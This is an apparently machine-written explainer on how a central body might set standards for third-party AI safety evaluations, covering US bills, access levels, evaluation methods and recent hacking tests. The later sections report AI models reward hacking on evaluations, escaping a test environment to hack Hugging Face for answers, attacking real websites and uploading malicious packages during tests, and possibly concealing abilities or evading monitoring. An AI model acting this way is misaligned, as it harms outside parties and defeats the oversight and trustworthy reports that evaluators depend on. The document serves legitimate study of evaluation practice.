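# Central standards for AI safety evaluations carried out by separate bodies

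## Who tests AI models, and what a central body adds

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might try to get a model to break into a practice computer network or to explain a dangerous step in making a virus. They might also set it an impossible task and see whether it lies about having finished. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which several US laws and bills define as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer, the company that trains the model, runs its own evaluations before release and increasingly also hires outsiders, or gives them access, to run some.

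Outside evaluators mostly work by private arrangement with the companies whose models they test. A central body would change that. It is a national or international authority that sets standards for evaluations and supervises the organisations that perform them, but leaves most of the testing to others. Financial auditing works roughly this way in many countries. Accounting firms inspect companies' books, and a public authority oversees the rules they follow and who may practise.

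### Roles and terms

The developer builds the model and is responsible for it. The evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer, tests the model or reviews the developer's safety practices. A standard-setter specifies what a competent evaluation must include, such as how many days the evaluator gets and what its report must disclose. An accreditor formally recognises evaluators as competent, while a licensor grants the legal permission they need to carry out assessments. A regulator receives the findings and has legal power to act on them. A central body can set standards, license evaluators and regulate developers, or several agencies can share those jobs.

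An evaluation examines the model, while an audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and may include evaluations. People often use the two terms interchangeably. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its policy required, and the model could still be dangerous because the policy required the wrong tests. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard, so its value depends largely on how good that standard is.

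Standards bodies classify assessments by who carries them out. A developer that tests its own model performs a first-party assessment. A bank that tests a model before buying access to it performs a second-party assessment, because it has a customer's stake in the result. A third-party assessment comes from someone independent of both seller and buyer. Outside reviews could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that an internal team lacks, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group. The third-party label guarantees little, though, because it still applies to an evaluator that the developer picks, pays and can drop.

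### From a developer's lab to an official's desk

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, sets out in unusual detail who decides what about an AI model. Its July 2026 text would sort developers into three tiers, adding duties as a company grows.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None required, but a public report on each new model must cover how far third parties took part in assessing it |
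| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

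Suppose the bill were law, and a developer in the top tier had just finished training a model called Heron. The developer's own staff test Heron first, using the thresholds in the company's safety framework, its written rules for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum requirements for every framework. Within those minimums, the developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether to release Heron and whether its own employees may use it. The developer must publish a report that includes the results by release day.

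Next, the developer hires an independent verification organisation (IVO), the bill's name for a government-licensed evaluator. To get its licence from the Under Secretary, the IVO had to file a plan of its benchmarks and methods, so the Under Secretary has approved its general approach before it starts work on Heron. The IVO asks the developer for access to records, staff and systems. It may subcontract the biology questions to a specialist but remains responsible for the whole assessment. If the developer materially limits what the IVO can see, the IVO must record that in its report.

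The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. A lead partner signs each report, which goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a finished report before the Under Secretary reads it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it is fixing, and the IVO has seven more to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with that opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

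The Under Secretary can now order a further assessment, for instance to check whether the findings can be reproduced. Only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend Heron, and only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that reaches the same conclusion has 72 hours to refer the case.

Heron may have been on sale for months before the first IVO report arrives, since the assessment duties do not require the developer to wait for it before release. By contrast, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the MONITOR Act, a newer bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before release. The yearly auditor checks whether the developer obeyed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill that sets out the IVO's role defines "good enough" as mitigation under which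 a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests of Heron cannot settle that alone, because somebody also has to put a value on the benefits, and the bill initially gives that job to a private organisation.

### Current practice

Today's arrangements are much looser. Government institutes do some of the testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. Developers invite nonprofits and companies to do other evaluations.

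Those invitations can leave evaluators too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before public release. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit, then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The SecureBio case illustrates the limits of a voluntary standard, since SecureBio publicly disclosed the shortfall under AEF-1 but had no means under the standard of getting the missing days.

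Some developers are moving towards working more closely with outside evaluators. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

The same month, President Trump met the heads of the leading companies and unveiled a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary but left room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).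 Because the pledge says "auditor or evaluator", a company could keep it by hiring a firm to review its procedures, without any outsider testing a model. A White House body called the SI Force has since set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

Testing is voluntary in that developers choose their evaluators freely, but they still face government pressure. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government used export control law, which Congress did not write with model evaluations in mind. Hashim and colleagues describe the pre-release approval in Schiff's bill as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. There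 is no published rule on which evidence from a developer will satisfy officials.

### Why set standards and leave the testing to others

A shortage of qualified staff is the first obstacle for a government that distrusts developers' own tests and wants to do all the testing itself. Andrew Freedman told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He has an interest in the answer because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for IVO legislation, but other people in the field also describe a shortage. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. An agency that tried to test everything would be recruiting from this same small pool. Delegation does not create new experts, but it lets the government use those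 who would rather not work for it.

The amount of work also matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to track risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from public releases, and report within seven days if it determined that an earlier clean finding no longer held. This is closer to ongoing supervision than to a single test at release, and it would be needed at every top-tier developer at once. With models arriving on two weeks' notice, a single public laboratory would soon have a backlog, which would either delay releases or force it to cut back its tests.

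If testing is delegated, the government holds fewer of developers' secrets but must still protect those it receives, so protecting secrets is a weaker reason to delegate than it first appears. A central body that reads reports has less need for its own copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which a thief would most want. But it cannot supervise much from a polished summary alone, and under the July text the Under Secretary could demand the unredacted report and the material behind it.

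The best argument for putting a central body over evaluators, rather than leaving them to compete, is about bargaining power. Developers "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR. An evaluator that insists on 20 days can lose the work to one that accepts four. If a central body requires 20 days of everyone, evaluators can no longer compete by accepting less time. A coalition of advocacy groups made a broader version of the case in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for mandatory independent evaluations and for standards set by the government rather than the companies.

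A central body is less likely to make the tests themselves more accurate, at least soon. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, thinks accuracy is getting worse as systems grow more complex. CDT calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers want. An authority can order more time, fuller access and honest disclosure, but no order can make a test predict how a model will behave in the world. If the authority writes a weak test into its rules, every evaluator will run that weak test. Even so, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best evidence on safety that the industry has.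 Because this evidence is poor, there is reason to keep the standards easy to revise.

### The laws and bills, as of early December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees, with Energy and Commerce in the lead. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no public sign that the hearing took place. In November Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would displace only weaker state laws, whereas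 the July text would have barred states from adding new duties in areas such as outside audits.

On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the bill, including the requirement for outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

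Little time is left in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then has to start again, in a House and Senate that Democrats will control. Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026) reported that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's current senior Democrat, is in line to chair it. Assessments would take time to begin even if a bill passed quickly. The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules and requires top-tier developers to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. If Congress passed that text early in 2027, the companies could have until the second half of 2028 to hire one.

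Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have worked on a separate draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By late September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). After the election, Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

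Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which became public on 16 October. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, a lighter requirement than getting a licence. They would periodically assess developers and their models. Commerce would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters.

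The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is one of a few state laws on frontier safety, along with statutes in California and New York. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would bring all three under federal control. These state laws complicate NPR's flat statement that no legal mandate for third-party evaluation yet exists. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists state rules on third-party audits among those that Anthropic's draft would override, and names Illinois among the states whose safeguards are in dispute. NPR's statement is safest read narrowly, as a remark about tests of models and how extensive they must be.

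The other is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet those duties. NPR describes the Act as recommending, but not requiring, that large developers use outside evaluators.

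## Writing a standard that makes evaluations comparable

Laws that call for outside evaluations mostly leave the choice of method to others. Two competent, honest evaluators can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A standard makes their work comparable if a reader of both reports can attribute any difference in results to the models or to random variation of a known size, rather than to how each evaluator set up the test.

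### One model, two verdicts

Take Heron, the invented model used earlier to follow the FRONTIER Act. Suppose its developer's safety framework treats a model as dangerous if it can solve more than 15% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. Evaluator A gives Heron one attempt at each task. Heron solves 12, so A reports 12% and a pass. Evaluator B gives Heron ten attempts at each task and counts it as solved if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, Heron has about a 28% chance of failing all ten (0.88¹⁰). B should therefore expect Heron to solve about 72% of the tasks, and reports a clear fail.

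The threshold was incomplete, because "solves 15% of the tasks" has no definite meaning without a number of attempts, so neither evaluator made a mistake. Which count is better depends on the risk. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and can keep trying until it does, so B's count better reflects the threat. Someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may have no easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one, so A's count is arguably fairer in that case.

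A's 12% is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 tasks. The 95% interval (roughly, the range of true success rates that fit the result) runs from about 6% to 18%. That range includes the 15% threshold, so A can't call the result a pass or a fail. If the success rate stayed at 12%, A would need about 450 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 15%. Repeating the same 100 tasks would measure Heron's performance on those tasks more precisely, but it would not make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

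B's 72% assumes that every task is equally hard for Heron and that the attempts are independent. If Heron always solves the same 12 tasks and never solves the other 88, ten attempts still give 12%. Real models nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others, so the true figure could be anywhere between 12% and 72%. Because no formula can convert A's result into B's, the evaluators have to run the same number of attempts.

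The table shows what a standard could fix for Heron. The numbers are only illustrations.

| What the standard fixes | How A and B could differ without it | Possible clause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A tests for finding flaws in software, B for complete attacks | Measure whether the model can take over a small company network without human help |
| Tasks | B picks harder ones | Both use the same 100 tasks, unseen by the developer |
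| Harness (the tools, memory and instructions around the model) | B lets the model run code and keep notes, A does not | Both use one named harness, plus the best alternative each can build |
| Elicitation (the effort to bring out the model's best) | B improves its prompts for three weeks, A for an afternoon | At least ten working days of tuning, on separate practice tasks |
| Attempts | One against ten | Ten per task; report the success rate per attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once |
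| Spending | A stops each attempt at $5, B at $200 | $50 per attempt, with a note if results were still improving |
| Scoring | A counts a success that exploited a bug in the test | Report the score with and without such successes |
| Uncertainty | A gives a bare 12% | A 95% interval, by a named formula |
| Logs | Nobody can find out why the scores differ | Keep every transcript and the exact model version |
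| Wording | A writes "safe", B writes "dangerous" | Write "below", "above" or "inconclusive", and state the test conditions |

The clause on attempts removes most of the gap between 12% and 72%, if the threshold uses the same measure. Heron could still pass or fail on the 6% to 18% interval, depending on the burden of proof. It fails if the developer must show that the model is below the threshold, because the interval reaches 18%, but passes if the evaluator must show that the model is above it, because the interval starts at 6%. Choosing between these rules is a policy decision about who bears the uncertainty, not a statistical one. A central body could also let evaluators return "inconclusive", as in the table, but it would then have to say whether the developer may release the model while the evaluator runs more tasks.

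### The Network's best-practice document

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to an international text on these points. A group of government institutes finished it in July 2026. It gives outside evaluators non-binding guidance, in the order they would do the work.

An evaluator first writes down why it is doing the evaluation. It then defines exactly what it wants to measure, states what falls outside the definition and measures each skill separately. "Hacking ability" would be too loose a definition for Heron, because finding a flaw in a program and moving through a network are different skills, and a single average could hide a large gap between them. The evaluator also has to explain why its tasks are good evidence of the ability it wants to measure.

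Next, the body writing the standard chooses among existing tests. It should read individual questions where it can and check whether they are numerous and varied enough. It should also check whether a test has become too easy to separate the best models, and whether models may have seen the answers in training.

The Network says evaluators should always score models by the same criteria and with the same graders, but may vary how they elicit answers depending on the purpose. They hold the prompt constant to find out whether it works better on one model than another. To measure the best each model can do, they may have to adapt the prompt, since a model can do badly on a prompt that doesn't suit it.

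Elicitation gets the most specific advice. Evaluators adjust prompts and settings by trial and error, and if they do this on the same tasks they later report results for, the adjustments will look more effective than they are. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks to inspect by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

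On a test as small as Heron's, this remedy would leave only about 25 of the 100 tasks for the final result. Three successes in 25 is still 12%, but the 95% interval widens to roughly 4% to 30% under Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. (For the original 100 tasks, the same formula gives 7% to 20%, slightly different from the simpler calculation above, so the standard should name one formula.) According to a footnote in the document, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks usually matters more, so a binding standard would do better to set a minimum number of untouched tasks.

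Evaluators should record the settings that affect a model's answers, including how much reasoning it may do, whether its safeguards are on and which company's servers it runs on. The same model can have materially different abilities when served by different providers. Evaluators should make several attempts at each task and report how they combined the results. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Evaluators should keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader, and record the exact versions of the model and the test code. They should start with small trial runs and read transcripts for signs of cheating, misunderstood instructions or refusals, then report the results with their uncertainty.

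Preregistration, one of the most useful ideas, appears only in the glossary. It means that the evaluator agrees on its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it starts working with the model. Under preregistration, A and B would each have had to set the number of attempts before seeing any scores, so neither could have picked the number that gave the result its client wanted.

The document would only partly have prevented the split verdict on Heron. It would have required A and B to disclose how they counted successes, so a reader could see why they disagreed, but it would not have made them count the same way.

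### What the members left open

The document covers automatically graded tests of models, mainly tests of capability. It excludes agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, though the Network thinks much of the advice applies to them too. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. A regulator worried about catastrophic risk would want most of these. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the Network's members will next work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

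Some of the gaps are disagreements. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that members agreed on clear objectives, repeatable methods and headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also had not decided how much to publish when the details might help someone misuse a model, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. Attendees also failed to agree on how flexible report templates should be, which matters for comparability because a loose template lets one body report a number that another leaves out.

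By July, according to AISI, three institutes had published papers on some of these questions. Singapore's paper covered testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible, while withholding sensitive material such as chemical and biological datasets. France's advised evaluators who are short of money to start with the decision their work will inform, run light tests first, and test in more depth only if those find something.

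That is sensible advice for a research institute. Making it a rule for paid evaluators is riskier when a release date is approaching, because a light test may miss problems that a more thorough one would find. The Network's July text leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice and which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. A central body would have to answer both questions before it could judge whether a low-cost evaluation was negligent.

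### OpenAI's guidance for its testers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) recommends designing each evaluation around the claim it is meant to support. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably put together. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either a shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary the safeguards are meant to stop.

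OpenAI gives examples of how much the setup can affect scores. Its GPT-5.5 model did better on simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work, which helped the model keep the relevant details during a long task. When AISI raised the budget in one hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. In such cases, OpenAI advises calling the score a lower bound.

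It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure it. If an attempt on one of Heron's tasks cost $20 and succeeded 12% of the time, each success would cost about $167 on average. The difference between $20 and $167 would hardly matter to a criminal group, so a low success rate may not be very reassuring.

Scoring can change a result as much as the budget does. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Discounting those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. The problem is common, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating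 in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

OpenAI wants standards to require that reports give the claim, the task content, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distortions such as cheating, refusals and broken tasks. This list overlaps heavily with the table above. The main omission is a rule for turning a score into a verdict. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.

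OpenAI has a stake in some of its recommendations. It asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, which is reasonable because customers use Codex. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. If OpenAI's models work best in Codex, that comparison would favour them. A central body should choose the harness itself, or require results from several.

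### Why the test conditions belong in the result

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. The network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

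The test conditions matter a great deal here, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes them. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI security team was there to respond. One important Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. An error in the router's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they began closer to their target than AISI had intended.

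All of that made the models' job easier than a real attack on a well-run company, but other conditions probably held them back. AISI noted that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but the institute thinks it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

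A headline that AI can hack hardened companies would overstate this result, but the router error is not a reason to dismiss it. A standard could require a sentence like this: with safeguards off, no defenders responding and a head start inside the network, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 12 of 12 runs at a median cost of $168. Twelve runs on a single network have the same limit as repeated attempts at Heron's tasks, because they show that the model succeeds reliably on this network but show little about how it would do on another.

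Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, also evaluated GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones in a test that uses real software and hardware. The model solved none of the top "Elite" challenges. These results may seem to conflict with AISI's, but both could be right because the two organizations measured different things. The model scored higher on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that one evaluator's labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for a model, so a standard can't simply ask for "hard" tests.

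The model's name isn't precise enough either. AISI first found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated networks. If a standard required only the model's name, both results would be listed under "Claude Mythos Preview".

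### Tests that reached real systems

To test hacking ability, evaluators ask a model to attack computer systems, often with its safeguards off. In 2026 several of these tests, many of them involving the firm Irregular, reached real targets. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended.

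In August, OpenAI (2026) described how one of these tests went wrong. In Irregular's exercise, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The target's made-up name happened to match a real web domain. The model exploited the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then used credentials it found there.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic's incidents also involved an open connection, which the company attributed to a miscommunication. In one case, the model realised that its target was real and stopped. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that was then downloaded 15 times.

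AISI's own incident in July had a different cause, because the institute had opened the connection on purpose so that the models could fetch tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The instructions named the simulated networks that were in scope but, as OpenAI explained, did not specify how the models could and could not use the internet. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour.

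A standard could address much of this in a few simple clauses. Before a test starts, someone should try to connect to the outside world from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Fictional targets should have names that cannot exist on the public internet. If the test needs a connection, the instructions should specify what the model may use it for, a person should watch the traffic, and a written rule should define when to stop. Lahav told Bloomberg that Irregular solved its problem the same day, which suggests that a routine check could have caught it.

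Banning all internet access would be simpler, but it would make some tests less realistic. Lahav and AISI have argued that controlled access may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. Isolation can also fail. Mowshowitz recounts an earlier case in which an internal OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a hacking evaluation. OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. The standard therefore has to require monitoring even for tests that are supposed to be sealed.

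OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident. If each developer settles these matters separately, an evaluator with four clients may have to follow four sets of rules. Because one of the failures happened at a government institute, the safety clauses should bind public testers as well as private ones.

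### Tests, processes or outcomes

A central body can write a standard in roughly three ways. It can prescribe the tests, for example by having every evaluator run the same 100 hacking tasks. It can require a process, as the Network's document would if it were binding. Or it can require an outcome, such as a level of risk that a model must not exceed, and let evaluators decide how to show that the model meets it.

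Prescribed tests give the most comparable results and are the easiest to check, but they also go out of date fastest. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Models solved it the first time AISI used it, so a regulation that named Zero Energy as the test would have been obsolete before it took effect. Infobae reported that the institute has warned that new simulations may be overtaken before they are finished.

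Publishing a prescribed test creates a second problem, because models may be trained on the tasks and score well from memory. This can happen without any cheating by the developer if the tasks end up in a large collection of web pages used for training. The central body could keep the tasks secret and replace them often, but then outsiders could not easily check whether the tasks were any good.

Process rules last longer because instructions like "keep full logs" and "tune on separate tasks" will still make sense for next year's models. The European Union's Code of Practice partly takes this approach. As the Network notes, it calls for evaluations to be reproducible and for their results to hold outside the test. But Heron shows the weakness of process rules. A and B could both follow every step and still disagree, and an evaluator under commercial pressure could carefully document a series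 of weak choices.

An outcome rule directly addresses what the public cares about, and it doesn't tie evaluators to old methods. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it under any kind of standard. But if someone can specify the required outcome, a good score alone isn't enough to satisfy an outcome rule.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard that is. Its July text requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a test that weighs benefits against risks by the probability and size of each but gives no number. Suppose Heron's benefits were worth $10 billion. If the test simply compared expected benefits with expected damage, Heron would pass even if it were certain to cause one incident costing $1 billion, roughly the bill's minimum for a catastrophe measured by damage. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the break-even probability would be 1%, so an evaluator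 who estimated 0.5% would pass Heron and one who estimated 2% would fail it.

No set of 100 hacking tasks could settle that dispute, because the answer depends on how many attackers would use Heron and how well their targets could defend themselves. The rule also permits more risk as a model becomes more valuable, so if Heron's benefits doubled, the acceptable probability of disaster would double too. Some people will find that reasonable, since society accepts risks from other useful technologies. But the developer will usually know most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to estimate them generously.

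Besides the outcome rule, the bill would revoke evaluators' licences if technology made their approved methods obsolete. That should discourage outdated tests, but it wouldn't make different evaluators use similar methods. A more promising provision directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for all assessments. Those requirements could specify details that change slowly, such as how to count attempts, what to log and how to treat an inconclusive score. They could also refer to a short list of shared tests that officials can replace without rewriting the regulation.

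Officials could also set a numerical limit there, such as a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe that no benefit could offset. Evaluators would still disagree about whether Heron was under the limit, but they would be estimating the same quantity, and a reader could see how far apart their estimates were.

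## How much an evaluator is allowed to see

Even when a standard fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring, the result is weak evidence if the developer shows the evaluator too little. For example, two evaluators might put the same biology questions to Heron for a month, one through the public app and the other using a version with its safeguards off. The second evaluator can also read Heron's reasoning and ask staff how they trained it. If both report that Heron gave no dangerous help, the result from the app may show only that the filters worked that month.

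### What each kind of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks of testing through the public interface. Safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may stop the evaluator from collecting enough answers. Testing also starts only after the model is released, so the findings can't delay the release.

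Before release, a developer can offer a "helpful-only" version of its model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and can let the evaluator switch off the filters on questions and answers. Testing the model this way shows roughly what an attacker could get by getting past every safeguard. It doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to break, so the evaluator needs the protected version as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed because it didn't know the answer, refused to give it or held back on purpose.

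With black-box access, an evaluator sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. An evaluator who asks a question 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is directly, at least if it is short and can be written down in advance. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data, which may bring out abilities that the developer's safety training hid without removing.

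White-box access lets the evaluator study and alter the model's internal activity. The evaluator can work on the developer's premises or through remote tools, so the developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the weights. On openly available models, researchers have used white-box methods to find harmful behaviour that questioning the model did not reveal. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model.

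Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the model. Internal test results can show whether the developer published only the flattering ones, and interviews can show how staff really made a release decision. Records matter most for models that a developer uses only internally, since an outsider may not know such a model exists. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest tracking a company's use of computing power to detect large undisclosed training runs. They add that this is technically hard, so in lighter audits the auditor has to take the company's word for it.

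### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and scope | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, one system | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
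| AAL-2, moderate | Months, one or more systems and company practices | Grey-box access, internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, the whole company | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
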